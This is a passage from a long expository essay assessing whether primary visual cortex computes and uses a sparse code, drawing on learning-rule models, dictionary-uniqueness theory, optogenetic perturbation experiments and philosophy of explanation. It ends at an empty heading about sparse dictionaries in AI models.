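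Sparse coding is an instance of this rule when the dictionary has only one element. Take the absolute-value penalty, an element w of length 1, and a coefficient that cannot be negative. The best coefficient is u − λ if u exceeds λ, and zero otherwise. Putting it back into the cost gives

E = ½|x|² − ½[max(u − λ, 0)]²

Learning cannot change the first term, so lowering the average cost means raising the average squared excess of u over λ. The corresponding f is max(u − λ, 0), so the same equations describe a unit that minimises the cost of describing images and a neuron that merely has a firing threshold and linear plasticity.

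Independent component analysis follows the rule with a linear neuron and nonlinear plasticity. The BCM model of plasticity, in which moderate firing weakens synapses and strong firing strengthens them, also follows the rule. Brito and Gerstner also combined a realistic spiking neuron model with a plasticity rule fitted to data from visual cortex, and the resulting f was similar to that of the BCM model.

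Two artificial signals, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, show why such different rules agree. The first is zero 90% of the time and otherwise +3.16 or −3.16 with equal probability. It resembles the output of an edge detector, which is close to zero for most patches and occasionally very large. The second is Gaussian, which is closer to the output of a filter with random weights.

| Quantity | Mostly zero signal | Gaussian signal | Model that uses it |
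| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean absolute value | 0.32 | 0.80 | Sparse coding, which minimises it |
| Mean fourth power | 10 | 3 | Independent component analysis by kurtosis, which maximises it |
| Mean squared excess over 2 | 0.07 | 0.006 | A Hebbian neuron with a threshold of 2, which maximises it |
| Mean square | 1 | 1 | A linear Hebbian neuron, which maximises it |

The third row counts only values above +2. The first three quantities all distinguish the mostly zero signal from the other. To have the same variance as the other signal, it must take large values when it isn't zero, and all three quantities are sensitive to that pattern. Someone who found a neuron tuned to this signal could not tell which of the three the neuron had optimised. The mean square is the same for both signals, so it would not drive a linear neuron to become tuned to either. The same holds for any two filters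 of equal length on whitened images, because whitening gives their outputs the same variance.

To predict which functions f lead to edge detectors, Brito and Gerstner defined a selectivity index:

SI = (⟨F(l)⟩ − ⟨F(g)⟩) / σ_F

Here l is a Laplacian variable, whose distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, and g is a Gaussian variable. Both have a variance of 1, and the positive number σ_F puts different functions on a common scale. The variable l represents the output of an edge detector. If f(u) = u³, then F(u) = u⁴/4. The mean fourth power is 6 for l and 3 for g, so the index is positive and the neuron should learn an edge detector. The index is zero for f(u) = u and negative for f(u) = −u³.

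Brito and Gerstner first compared five candidate receptive fields on whitened photographs: random weights, two waves that filled the patch, a round field with a contrasting surround, and a Gabor function. The Gabor function gave the highest average F for all five models. They then trained single neurons from random starting weights, using ten functions and the same ten with the sign reversed. Seven of the ten produced localized, oriented fields, and reversing the sign of these seven produced random patterns. The linear function produced no selectivity. Two functions with f(u) = f(−u) produced fields that were localized but not oriented.

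Because these were single neurons, the edge detectors cannot have depended on overcompleteness or on competition between units. They also did not depend on sparse activity, in the sense of a low firing rate, because a linear neuron with a suitable plasticity rule will learn an edge detector even though it responds to every patch. In Brito and Gerstner's simulations, competition made the neurons differ. Networks of 50 and 1,000 neurons that inhibited one another developed receptive fields at many positions and orientations, whereas isolated neurons mostly came to prefer horizontal or vertical edges.

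If a neuron can acquire an edge detector without competing with other neurons, edge detectors in V1 are no evidence that neurons there compete to explain an image.

The reduction to a Hebbian rule is exact only for a single unit. For networks, Brito and Gerstner dropped a term from the learning rule. They admit this has no theoretical justification, but the receptive fields in their simulations did not change qualitatively. The claim about overcompleteness also assumes nearly perfect whitening. When they used the original filter from the 1996 model, which left coarse variation slightly too strong, small networks learned patterns that extended over most of the patch, while the network of 1,000 neurons learned smaller fields, including more localized ones. The input to V1 is unlikely to be perfectly white, so the cortex might need many competing neurons after all.

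Even the finer details of the receptive fields may not identify the objective. Rehn and Sommer matched the variety of shapes recorded in macaques by using a fixed penalty for each active unit. In Brito and Gerstner's simulations, this penalty produced somewhat shorter fields than the other rules, but changing the network size or the whitening had a larger effect than changing the rule. A modeller who matches the recorded shapes may therefore have found the right network size and preprocessing rather than the right penalty.

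The agreement between rules extends beyond photographs. Brito and Gerstner found that the same five functions also all ranked the same field best out of three candidates for recorded speech, for simulated input to the next visual area, and for images from misaligned eyes. Different algorithms also gave similar results in the rearing models of Hunt and colleagues. *Tensor decompositions of higher-order correlations by nonlinear Hebbian plasticity* gives a more general mathematical result. For a very broad class of rules, the stable outcomes of learning include patterns determined by correlations among several inputs at once. The rule determines which correlations matter, but they have to be present in the input.

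Brito and Gerstner conclude that the evidence leaves an "indeterminacy at the computational level", meaning Marr's level of goals. They think nonlinear Hebbian learning is a better candidate for what the models have in common. But nonlinear Hebbian learning is an algorithm for learning the weights, and it leaves open how an adult V1 computes its response to a particular image.

### What the fit still excludes

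A defender of sparse coding can reply that rival models are the same theory under other names. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* groups models that use a sparse prior, maximise kurtosis or maximise information into a single class of algorithms. Bell and Sejnowski's objective has no explicit sparseness term, but their S-shaped curve introduces sparseness. The method works exactly when the curve matches the distribution of the independent components, and the curve they chose suits distributions with sharper peaks and longer tails than a Gaussian. K-means can also count as an extreme sparse code, with exactly one unit active for each patch.

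The same reply applies to one kind of predictive coding, in which a network predicts its input and uses the errors to correct its description of that input. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) treats the 1996 model as a special case of this scheme, with a sparse prior and almost the same procedures for inference and learning. With a Gaussian prior instead, the same network produces receptive fields that spread further across the image patch.

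If all these models are versions of sparse coding, as this defence holds, then the receptive fields support only a broad theory, that V1 neurons become tuned to features whose strength is usually near zero and occasionally very high. That is a substantive claim about development, but it doesn't imply that V1 penalises activity or searches for a sparse description. Independent component analysis does neither when it processes an image, because it only applies filters. Inferring a mechanism from the 1996 result requires the narrower theory that V1 does penalise activity or search for a sparse description.

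Image classifiers are also harder to treat as a form of sparse coding, since they learn from labels. Lufkin and colleagues predicted that their classifier would not learn localized fields from signals with an elliptical distribution, even if the signals had high kurtosis. Multiplying Gaussian noise patches by a contrast that varies randomly from patch to patch gives one such distribution. This prediction does not distinguish the classifier from sparse coding, though, because an elliptical distribution is the same in every direction after whitening. A rule that compares the outputs of single filters would therefore not favour a localized one either.

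The better defence is that many rules fail, which most people overlook. Brito and Gerstner estimate that only about half of all possible functions f are suitable, since reversing the sign of a suitable function makes it unsuitable. Suppose there were ten equally likely rules, and five of them, including sparse coding, always produced edge detectors while the other five never did. Finding edge detectors in V1 would raise the probability of each successful rule from 10% to 20%. The observation is therefore evidence for sparse coding, but it supports the other four successful rules just as much.

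Half may also be too low an estimate for rules that a real neuron could follow. If f is zero for negative inputs and grows as some power of positive ones, any power above 1 produces simple-cell-like fields. A neuron with linear plasticity needs only a firing threshold above zero to learn them. Brito and Gerstner infer that such fields are much easier to learn than researchers used to think. If they are right, we can infer less from the fields about why V1 has them.

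An objective is also a more convincing explanation if edge detectors serve it well, because if they barely improved the code, it would be hard to see how pressure towards that objective could have shaped the cortex. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, note that earlier estimates of this improvement disagreed. Some studies judged the correlations that only independent component analysis can remove to be generally insignificant, while others reported a gain of more than 100% over methods that remove only pairwise correlations. Lewicki and Olshausen estimated that a sparse dictionary needs about 14% fewer bits than principal components to encode small image patches. That is a clear advantage in compression, but nobody has shown that V1 benefits from it.

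### When the images determine the dictionary

The comparison so far assumes that natural images have a characteristic sparse dictionary for all these methods to find. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that a dataset has only one such dictionary under certain conditions. They assume that every data point is an exact weighted sum of at most k elements from a dictionary of m elements. The dictionary must satisfy the *spark condition*, which means that two different sets of coefficients, each with at most k active, never produce the same data point. If the data also include enough varied examples of each combination of elements, any dictionary of m elements that reproduces the data with at most k active must match the original, except for the order of the elements and their scale, including their sign.

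The two-pixel dictionary with the elements (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707) shows how sparsity affects whether patches can identify a dictionary. If each patch uses only one element, all patches lie on three lines through the origin. One patch from each line is then enough to recover the elements, up to sign and length, because three elements can reproduce those patches with one active element each only if they lie along the same three lines. If patches may use two elements, different coefficients can produce the same patch. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.414) both produce (1, 1). Any two elements that point in different directions can describe every possible patch, so the patches cannot be used to tell which dictionary produced them.

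For larger dictionaries, the proofs need huge amounts of data. One version requires k + 1 random examples of every combination of k elements. With 192 elements, as in the 1996 model, and 10 active at a time, that would be about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ patches, whereas Olshausen and Field used about 400,000. Hillar and Sommer point out that this much data is sufficient but may not be necessary, and that computer experiments succeed with less. They also leave open whether a learning algorithm will find the unique dictionary, since it could get stuck on a worse one.

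Natural images satisfy the assumptions only approximately. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the theory to noisy data and proved that, for small enough noise, the error in the recovered elements is at most proportional to the noise. If the modeller assumes too large a dictionary, the guarantee still covers some of the original elements, but fewer as the excess grows. Garfinkle and Hillar suggest that Gabor-like patterns may in some sense be "canonical", since many algorithms find them in many collections of photographs.

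That is a reasonable conjecture for dictionaries of moderate size. But nobody knows how many elements natural images have, or whether the idea of a true number even makes sense for them. Olshausen's highly overcomplete dictionaries contained new types of elements, so the answer seems to depend partly on the size the modeller chooses. (The same difficulty affects the dictionaries that researchers fit to AI models.)

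If the dictionary is canonical, that would strengthen Resemblance, because V1 would match a property of natural images rather than the accidental result of one program. But it would weaken Exclusivity, because every successful sparse coding method would have to find the same dictionary, whatever its penalty or procedure, so finding it in V1 would not show how V1 arrived at it.

Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment in which researchers compressed image patches to half their dimensions by mixing the pixels at random, then trained a sparse dictionary on the result. The dictionary elements looked like noise, but correlating the coefficients with the original patches recovered the usual Gabor patterns. The code had captured the same structure as before, even though it wasn't visible in the dictionary. A good sparse code therefore need not have V1-like elements, and their presence is not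 enough to show that a system uses such a code.

### Conditions that separate the objectives

If several objectives agree on the receptive fields for natural photographs, the way to distinguish them is to find conditions under which they disagree. Matthew Chalk, Olivier Marre and Gašper Tkačik have developed a framework for this. Its basis is the information bottleneck, which Chalk, Marre and Tkacik (2016), in *Relevant sparse codes with variational information bottleneck*, adapted to find features that are both relevant and sparse. For an input X and a relevant variable Y, one looks for the neural response R that maximises

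I(R; Y) − γ I(R; X)

I(R; Y) is the information the response carries about the relevant variable, and I(R; X) is the information it carries about the whole input. The constant γ sets the penalty for carrying information. If Y is the future of the input, the best code keeps only the information that helps predict it.

IST Austria's *Unifying the theories of neural information encoding* (2017) describes the broader framework from a paper on efficient, predictive and sparse coding. In this framework, the optimal code depends on three parameters: the noise, the goal, and the complexity of the signal. Efficient coding (transmitting as much information as the neurons' limits allow), predictive coding (here, keeping only information about the future) and sparse coding are each valid for a different range of values. The framework also includes mixed cases between these ranges that none of the older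 theories covered, such as very noisy neurons that have to encode sparse stimuli, or a code that is both sparse and predictive.

The two signals from the table show how changing the conditions can make two objectives select different signals. Suppose the mostly zero signal takes a new random value in every frame of a film, while the Gaussian signal keeps its value for a hundred frames. None of the quantities in the table depends on the order of the frames, so they all stay the same, and sparse coding would still select the mostly zero signal. But a neuron that can transmit only one signal and has to predict the next frame should transmit the Gaussian one, because the current value of the mostly zero signal gives no information about its future values. If instead the mostly zero signal keeps its value for a hundred frames and the Gaussian one changes in every frame, both objectives select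 the mostly zero signal, so finding that signal in the neuron's output cannot distinguish them.

Still photographs cannot distinguish an objective based on sparseness from one based on predictability, because they contain no information about time. Films of ordinary scenes might not distinguish them either, if sparse features also tend to persist. An experimenter would have to design stimuli in which the sparse features are not the predictable ones.

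A framework with adjustable parameters also has a weakness, because it can fit more results than any of the theories it contains. *Bayesian efficient coding* is even more flexible and lets the theorist choose almost any measure of what a code loses. According to IST Austria, Chalk regards flexibility as a strength, because the older theories could only succeed or fail. Tkačik adds that when a neuron doesn't behave as a theory predicts, it is very hard to tell whether the theory is wrong for that neuron or merely incomplete.

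Both points are fair, but a match obtained by adjusting all three parameters to fit one neuron's responses would be weak evidence of that neuron's goal. The test is much stronger if the experimenter measures the neuron's noise separately and controls the complexity of the stimulus, leaving only the goal to infer. In 2017 Chalk was designing experiments to classify neurons as efficient, predictive, sparse or some combination, and Marre's laboratory was developing stimuli to reveal the coding objectives of retinal neurons.

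## From objective to circuit: does V1 compute and use a sparse code?

Even if experiments like the ones Chalk was designing showed that V1's objective is a sparse code, they would leave two premises open: that V1 produces its responses by carrying out sparse inference (Realisation), and that later stages of the brain rely on the result (Use). Maps of receptive fields cannot settle either premise. The evidence has to come from neural connections, the timing of responses, and experiments that change the activity of chosen neurons.

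### One objective, many circuits

In the 1996 model, there are two equivalent ways to calculate the drive to a unit before the penalty:

bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ = Σ φᵢ(x, y) [I(x, y) − Î(x, y)]

The sum on the right runs over the pixels, and Î is the reconstruction. The left side suggests a network in which every unit filters the whole image and similar units inhibit one another. The right side suggests a network like those in predictive coding, where separate cells subtract the reconstruction from the image and pass on only the remainder, so the coding units need no connections among themselves. Both networks arrive at the same coefficients for every image, so an experimenter cannot distinguish them from the coding units' tuning curves. The experimenter would have to find either the inhibition between similar units or the cells that signal the remainder.

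The locally competitive algorithm, which Christopher Rozell and colleagues published in 2008, develops the left side into a network of neuron-like elements that all work at the same time. Olshausen, in *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits*, presents it as a candidate for the mechanism that evidence of sparse codes had left unexplained. Zhu and Rozell used this network to reproduce the context effects in V1. The internal state uᵢ of each unit changes according to

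τ duᵢ/dt = bᵢ − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ

The time constant τ sets how fast the state can change. With the absolute-value penalty, elements of length 1 and σ = 1, a unit gives no output until its state uᵢ exceeds λ, and above λ its output is uᵢ − λ. When the states stop changing, the outputs are the coefficients that minimize the objective. A unit below its threshold does not inhibit other units, so inhibition usually runs one way, from an active unit to a silent one.

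The equation also predicts a time course. With the two-pixel dictionary, the input (1, 1), λ = 0.2 and all three units starting at zero, the third unit crosses its threshold first, but the other two follow almost at once. The outputs of those two peak at about 0.32 roughly two time constants after the image appears, and return to zero only after about 13, or about 130 milliseconds if τ is 10 milliseconds. The competition is slow here because the first two elements together describe the input nearly as well as the third. The early response of such a network therefore resembles the output of a bank of filters, and explaining away shows up later. Real neurons also respond less over time for other reasons, such as fatigue, so the more informative prediction is that the neurons that stop should be the ones whose pattern another active neuron accounts for better.

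Learning is harder to fit into a cortex. The 1996 rule changes the connection between a pixel and a unit in proportion to the error at that pixel, and the error depends on the coefficient and the element of every other unit in the network. In *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese point out that a real synapse is unlikely to have this information. It has access to the activity of the two cells it joins and to its own strength. Their network, SAILnet, learns with three rules that need nothing more:

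ΔQᵢₖ ∝ nᵢ (Xₖ − nᵢ Qᵢₖ)

ΔWᵢⱼ ∝ nᵢ nⱼ − p²

Δθᵢ ∝ nᵢ − p

Xₖ is the brightness of pixel k, nᵢ is the number of spikes that unit i fires for an image, and p is the target average of nᵢ. The first rule adjusts the weight Q from a pixel to a unit. The second strengthens the inhibition W between two units that fire together more often than independent units would. The third raises the threshold θ of a unit that fires more than its target.

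The first rule looks like the 1996 rule, except that it subtracts only the unit's own contribution to the reconstruction instead of the whole reconstruction. Averaged over many images, the terms it leaves out are ⟨nᵢ nⱼ⟩ Qⱼₖ, one for each other unit j. If the units fire independently, ⟨nᵢ nⱼ⟩ is p². SAILnet's 1,536 units fired about 75 spikes per patch, so p is about 0.05 and p² is about 0.0025. The terms also tend to cancel, because some elements are light at a given pixel and others are dark. Zylberberg and colleagues prove that the local rule approximates the 1996 rule when activity is sparse and uncorrelated. They suggest this as a further benefit of sparseness, because it lets synapses with only local information learn a code that the units share.

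SAILnet produced receptive fields like those of macaques. The strengths of its inhibitory connections follow a lognormal distribution, with many weak connections and a few very strong ones, a prediction nobody had tested when the paper appeared. The units that fire most for an image also tend to fire first.

Networks of neuron-like units can therefore compute a sparse code, which had been in doubt. But several different circuits can do this, so even if the objective were correct, we could not infer from it which circuit V1 contains. In both the locally competitive algorithm and SAILnet, units with similar patterns suppress one another. The suppression is proportional to the overlap between the patterns in the locally competitive algorithm, while in SAILnet it reflects how often the units would otherwise fire together. Units in both networks inhibit each other directly, whereas an excitatory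 neuron in the cortex can inhibit another only through an inhibitory cell. The prediction for V1 is therefore about the net effect of one excitatory neuron on another, whatever route the signal takes.

### Suppression without inhibition

V1 neurons fire less in some contexts, and competition between model units can reproduce this. But Sachdev, Krause and Mazer (2012), in *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices*, warn against treating suppression, a drop in firing, as proof of inhibition. A cell may also fire less because its excitatory input has weakened, perhaps before the signal reaches the cortex.

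Recordings from inside cells can distinguish these causes because they measure excitation and inhibition separately. Sachdev and colleagues describe two such studies of how V1 responds when a stimulus grows beyond the receptive field. The one that used natural films attributed the lower activity to increased inhibition, while the one that used gratings found that excitation and inhibition fell together. Another intracellular study found that crossing stripes also reduced both excitation and inhibition, which suggests that the signal from the geniculate nucleus was already weaker.

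This limits what Zhu and Rozell's model can show, because its units produced all of the suppression by competing within V1. To the extent that the real effect of crossing stripes begins in the geniculate nucleus, the model produces suppression for the wrong reason. A geniculate contribution might also help explain why the model's effect was too small. A better test of competition within V1 is to change the activity of a V1 neuron while keeping the image the same.

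### Adding spikes to one neuron

For the input (1.4, 0.6), sparse inference in the two-pixel dictionary gives the coefficients 0.68, 0 and 0.73. If an experimenter forces the third unit up by 0.1, the first falls from 0.68 to 0.61 because their elements overlap. In a bank of fixed filters, the other units would not change. Many physiologists had reason to expect an increase instead, because excitatory neurons with similar preferences are more likely to be directly connected, and their connections are stronger. Extra spikes in one neuron might therefore raise the activity of others like it.

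In 2019, *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, by Chettih and Harvey, tested these two expectations against each other in excitatory neurons in the upper layers of V1 in awake mice. One added protein made some of these neurons fire under laser light, and another glowed when a neuron was active. While a mouse watched faint drifting gratings, the laser added about six spikes to a single neuron over a quarter of a second. On control trials, they aimed the laser at places with no light-sensitive neuron. Chettih and Harvey repeated this for 518 neurons and measured the effect on more than 150,000 pairs. They estimate that measuring any one pair reliably would take about 2,500 trials. They had only 150 to 200 per pair, so their conclusions are about averages over many pairs.

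On average, stimulating a neuron suppressed the activity of other neurons. The suppression was stronger between neurons that responded to the same gratings, after controlling for the distance between them and for fluctuations they shared from trial to trial. When the grating had the stimulated neuron's preferred orientation, the surrounding population's response to that orientation dropped by about 2%, which is a large effect for half a dozen spikes in one cell among thousands. A program trained to infer the orientation from the other neurons' activity, called a decoder, also became about 2% less accurate.

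This is the best evidence so far for Realisation. It tests competition directly, as the comparison of awake and anaesthetised rats did, but without a drug that changes the whole cortex. The result rules out a V1 made only of independent filters, and the effect has the sign that sparse inference predicts.

The finer predictions match the data less well. The overlap between two elements depends on the width of their stripes as well as their orientation, but Chettih and Harvey found no relation between influence and similarity in preferred stripe width. The most similar pairs overlap most, so they should also suppress each other most, but the few pairs whose moment-to-moment activity was most strongly correlated excited each other. Neurons less than 70 micrometres apart also had an excitatory effect on average.

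Chettih and Harvey speculate that the competitors may be small pools of nearly identical neurons, with mutual excitation inside each pool. They simulated a network in which similar neurons inhibit each other and gave it a mixture of gratings at 60° and 120°. The network responded much as it did to the two gratings separately, and neurons preferring 90° stayed quiet. A network with equally strong but untuned inhibition could not separate the mixture. Adding excitation between the most similar neurons preserved this ability and made responses to noisy input more consistent.

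The simulation shows that explaining away could occur despite the exceptions. But if a dictionary element corresponds to a pool of neurons, we can no longer compare the number of elements with the number of neurons, and V1 may be far less overcomplete as a code than its cell count suggests. The model was also deliberately simple. It shows that this kind of competition can explain away an ambiguous input, but the experiment did not show that V1 does this, because the mice never saw mixtures of gratings.

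### When similar neurons support each other

Later experiments found that the effect of stimulation depends on how many neurons fire and where they are. Oldenburg, Hendricks and colleagues (2024), in *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, stimulated groups of ten neurons while mice looked at a grey screen. The net effect was suppression, with activity falling significantly in 5.6% of the other neurons and rising significantly in 2.3%. But cells within 30 micrometres of a stimulated neuron became more active on average, while those 50 to 150 micrometres away became less active. Tightly packed groups suppressed their surroundings more than scattered ones did, probably because several of their neurons excite the same inhibitory cells.

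In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025) stimulated from one to 100 neurons at a time, always with the same preferred orientation, while the mice again saw only a grey screen. The team trained a decoder on responses to real gratings, then applied it to the activity that stimulation alone produced in other neurons. After stimulation of one or two neurons, the decoder predicted their preferred orientation less often than before, consistent with Chettih and Harvey's result. After stimulation of 10 to 100 neurons, it predicted that orientation more often.

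The surrounding excitatory neurons became less active on average whatever the size of the group, even though the second outcome looks like mutual support. Large groups suppressed neurons with the opposite orientation preference more than neurons with the same one, so the shared orientation stood out. This is still the reverse of explaining away, in which the most similar neurons should be suppressed the most.

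Orientation, however, is a crude stand-in for overlap. Suppose a unit that represents a light bar fires while the screen is blank. The description now contains a light bar that the image lacks, so subtracting the description from the image leaves a dark bar. Sparse inference would then excite units for dark bars at the same angle, and a decoder that uses only orientation would count this as support. The effect should be weaker in a large group containing both kinds of cell, because their errors cancel. It could be part of the explanation, but testing this would require knowing each neuron's pattern of light and dark.

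Ogando and colleagues also identified a route for the suppression. Excitatory neurons strongly activated inhibitory cells that contain the hormone somatostatin, especially those with the same preferred orientation. Stimulating about ten of these inhibitory cells with a shared preference most strongly suppressed excitatory neurons that also had that preference. These inhibitory cells provide the intermediate step that the locally competitive algorithm and SAILnet leave out. Stimulating them while mice viewed gratings also made their preferred grating easier for a decoder to distinguish, by reducing ambiguous activity.

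The clearest support comes from illusory contours, edges that people and mice perceive although nothing in the image marks them. In *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025), Shin, Ogando and colleagues found V1 neurons that respond to an illusory bar but not to other arrangements of the same segments. Stimulating these neurons with no image on the screen recreated the pattern of activity that the illusory bar produces in V1.

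The 1996 model cannot explain this result because its prior treats the coefficients as independent. An active unit can make a related unit more likely to be active only by changing what remains of the image to be explained. A prior that included the tendency of edges to continue along a line could produce both competition and completion. The result therefore counts against the simplest sparse coding model but does not rule out richer ones, which still lack independent support.

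The effect of one cell on another also depends on the visual input. In *Single-cell perturbations reveal adaptive, stimulus-dependent recurrence in visual cortex*, Kong (2026) reports broad suppression in ferrets, whose neighbouring V1 cells share their preferences, unlike those of mice. Cells whose activity was coupled supported each other at low contrast and suppressed each other at high contrast. In the locally competitive algorithm, higher contrast strengthens the competition, but the effect of one unit on another never changes sign. Models of the balance between excitation and inhibition do predict a change of sign, and in *The dynamical regime of mouse visual cortex shifts from cooperation to competition*, Podlaski (2022) uses one to study this shift in mice. Yet Chettih and Harvey saw competition in mice at a contrast of only 10%, so the contrast at which the effect reverses, if it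 does, must vary between species or conditions.

One result is hard to reconcile with the others. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* reports that stimulating a single neuron caused rapid, widespread excitation in mice resting quietly in front of a blank screen. Ogando and colleagues found suppression under apparently similar conditions. Timing may partly explain the discrepancy. The excitation appeared in recordings that took an image every 22 milliseconds, and if a brief burst were followed by longer suppression, slower recordings might show only the suppression.

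Together, the experiments suggest that a few extra spikes usually produce competition between neurons while a mouse is looking at something. Support appears among the closest and most strongly correlated neurons, when larger groups are stimulated, and in ferrets when the input is weak. V1 probably contains both competition and support, but standard sparse inference accounts only for competition.

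Competition is not unique to sparse coding either. *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks* simulates Chettih and Harvey's experiment in a network whose excitatory and inhibitory synapses both learn. After learning, extra input to one excitatory neuron suppressed others with similar tuning, because similarly tuned excitatory neurons had come to share feedback inhibition. Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, likewise explain the conflicting effects of single-neuron stimulation by different connection patterns. Such inhibition might serve mainly to keep excitation under control. The problem with Exclusivity therefore also applies to the circuit, because a connection pattern that sparse inference requires may exist for another reason.

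A sharper test would silence neurons instead of activating them. With the input (1, 1), the third unit in the two-pixel dictionary keeps the first and second silent. Silencing the third would make the other two rise from 0 to 0.8 each, because they would then be the best description of the input. With the input (1, 0), silencing the third unit would change nothing, because it is already silent. In V1, one could show a mouse two overlaid gratings, silence the neurons that respond to one of them, and look for cells that become active only during the silencing. Some cells would also become more active if inhibition were general, but under sparse inference one could predict from the image and the dictionary which cells would take over.

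### Information that is there and information that matters

Several of these experiments measure success with a decoder, which shows what a researcher can learn from V1. A decoder may combine the neurons in a way that no later brain area does, so recovering an orientation from a pattern of activity does not show that the pattern represents that orientation for the animal.

Baker and colleagues' distinction between carrying information and affecting behaviour applies here. They add that information may or may not be useful for an animal's goals. In their example, a rat is looking for food in a maze. Its brain might contain a detailed record of the texture of the walls, in a format that a simple decoder could read, even though the texture makes no difference to where the rat goes. If the rat needed a good place to climb out, the same information would become useful, but it still might not affect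 what the rat does.

Decoding is especially uninformative about sparse coding. In the two-pixel example, the first two filter responses are the brightness of the two pixels, so a decoder could recover the input perfectly from the filter responses. It would do slightly worse with the sparse coefficients, because the penalty shrinks them. Judging the codes by decoding accuracy would therefore favor the one without competition. Only experiments on later stages can test whether a sparse code makes processing there easier.

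Ogando and colleagues cite two experiments in which stimulating large groups of V1 neurons with similar preferences influenced mice's decisions, and another in which the effects spread to higher visual areas. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* describes how to trace that spread by stimulating V1 neurons that prefer the same orientation while recording from the areas around V1.

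A change in behaviour is much stronger evidence of use than successful decoding. It shows that activity in the chosen neurons can affect a decision, and so that some later stage responds to it, but not that this stage depends on V1's activity being sparse. A brain area that added up the output of many V1 neurons would also respond to the stimulation, even if it made no difference to that area whether each neuron was silent or weakly active. The experiments also stimulated large groups, which Ogando and colleagues found to strengthen their own orientation, so the behavioural results may be better evidence of mutual support than of competition.

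To test Use, an experimenter would have to change how sparse the code is while keeping its information about the image roughly constant, and then measure behaviour. They could try this by stimulating the same inhibitory cells as Ogando and colleagues, who found that stimulation suppressed ambiguous activity and made V1's response to a grating easier to decode. If mice also learned to tell gratings apart faster, or made fewer mistakes, that would be evidence that later areas benefit. If only the decoder improved, the mice would not have benefited from the change.

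### From a causal effect to a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use the history of neuroscience to explain what it takes to infer a mechanism, mainly for researchers who study AI models. They start from the same distinction between represented and used information and add two more. The first is between a component's causal relevance, meaning that it makes a difference, and its causal role, meaning the particular operation it performs. The second is between knowing the roles of several components and knowing their organisation, meaning how those roles depend on one another.

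Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. To test whether the brain uses the decoded information, Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing it and checking whether later activity or behaviour changes as expected.

Disturbing part of a circuit can have a clear effect that misleads about what that part normally does. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, yet the song recovers if the region is permanently destroyed. The immediate effect came at least partly from disrupting other circuits that had relied on normal input. Laser-driven spikes in V1 are just as sudden, so the suppression that follows might reflect competition that occurs whenever the animal sees, or it might be the circuit's reaction to spikes that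 the image didn't cause. Chettih and Harvey reduced this worry by keeping the stimulated neurons' activity within the range that strong gratings produce, but the timing and pattern of the spikes were still artificial.

To show how a circuit's parts are organised, Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a mouse brain region that prepares movements and has one half on each side of the brain. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to the pattern it would otherwise have followed. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. It took both experiments to show that each half can keep the plan and restore it in the other. An equivalent test in V1 would stimulate an excitatory neuron, then stimulate it again while blocking the somatostatin cells that share its preference. If similar neurons were no longer suppressed,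 the loop through those cells would be necessary for the suppression. Ogando and colleagues have tested each part of that loop separately, from excitatory to inhibitory cells and back.

By these standards, V1 research has established that activity represents orientation and can influence decisions, and that extra spikes in one neuron affect others in ways that depend on their tuning. Explaining away is a plausible role for the suppression, and researchers have found part of an organisation that could produce it. No experiment has separated this role from the control of excitation, or connected the sparseness of the code to behaviour.

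### What kind of explanation sparse coding offers

Some of the disagreement about sparse coding is about what counts as an explanation. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver hold that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon when it maps onto the mechanism responsible. The quantities in the model should correspond to the mechanism's components and their properties, and the dependencies between those quantities should correspond to causal relations. On their view, a model that only predicts the right responses describes the phenomenon without explaining it.

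The locally competitive algorithm partly meets this demand. Its units can correspond to excitatory neurons or small pools of them, its internal states to voltages, and its inhibition to the loop through somatostatin cells. But nothing in it corresponds to the excitation between similar neurons, and no experiment has confirmed the precise strength it gives to inhibition, which equals the overlap between two elements. On this view, the 1996 result alone explains very little about V1, because the fit between dictionary and receptive fields maps only the model's end product onto the cortex.

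A critic can reply that mapping parts answers only one kind of question. Even if physiologists had a complete wiring diagram of V1 and could predict every spike, someone could still ask why simple cells have localized, oriented receptive fields instead of the waves that principal components analysis finds. Identifying the wires that give a cell its receptive field would not explain this, just as listing a cash register's gears would not explain why it adds instead of multiplying.

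Mazviita Chirimuuta, also a philosopher, holds that efficient-coding models provide this other kind of explanation. They show why a design is good. Gabor-like fields suit a system that has to describe natural images with limited resources, and the same reasoning would apply to any circuit with that task. On this view, leaving out biological detail isn't a defect, because the detail wouldn't help explain why the design is good. This view is close to how Olshausen and Field first presented their result, and it doesn't need Realisation.

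The mechanist replies that a benefit explains why something exists only if the benefit helped cause it. A design can be good by accident, or it can serve one purpose well but exist because of another. Brito and Gerstner's model neurons became edge detectors through a threshold and an ordinary rule for changing synapses, and no advantage to the animal played a part in that process.

Chirimuuta could still defend a weaker claim, that such fields make an efficient code possible and that this is worth knowing about V1 however the fields arose. That is true, but it would also be true of a camera chip with the same filters. Explaining why V1 has these fields requires evidence about how they developed or evolved. The experiment that Hunt and colleagues proposed, in which animals grow up seeing noise with different degrees of sparseness, would provide some.

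## Sparse dictionaries for AI models and how they differ from the V1 models

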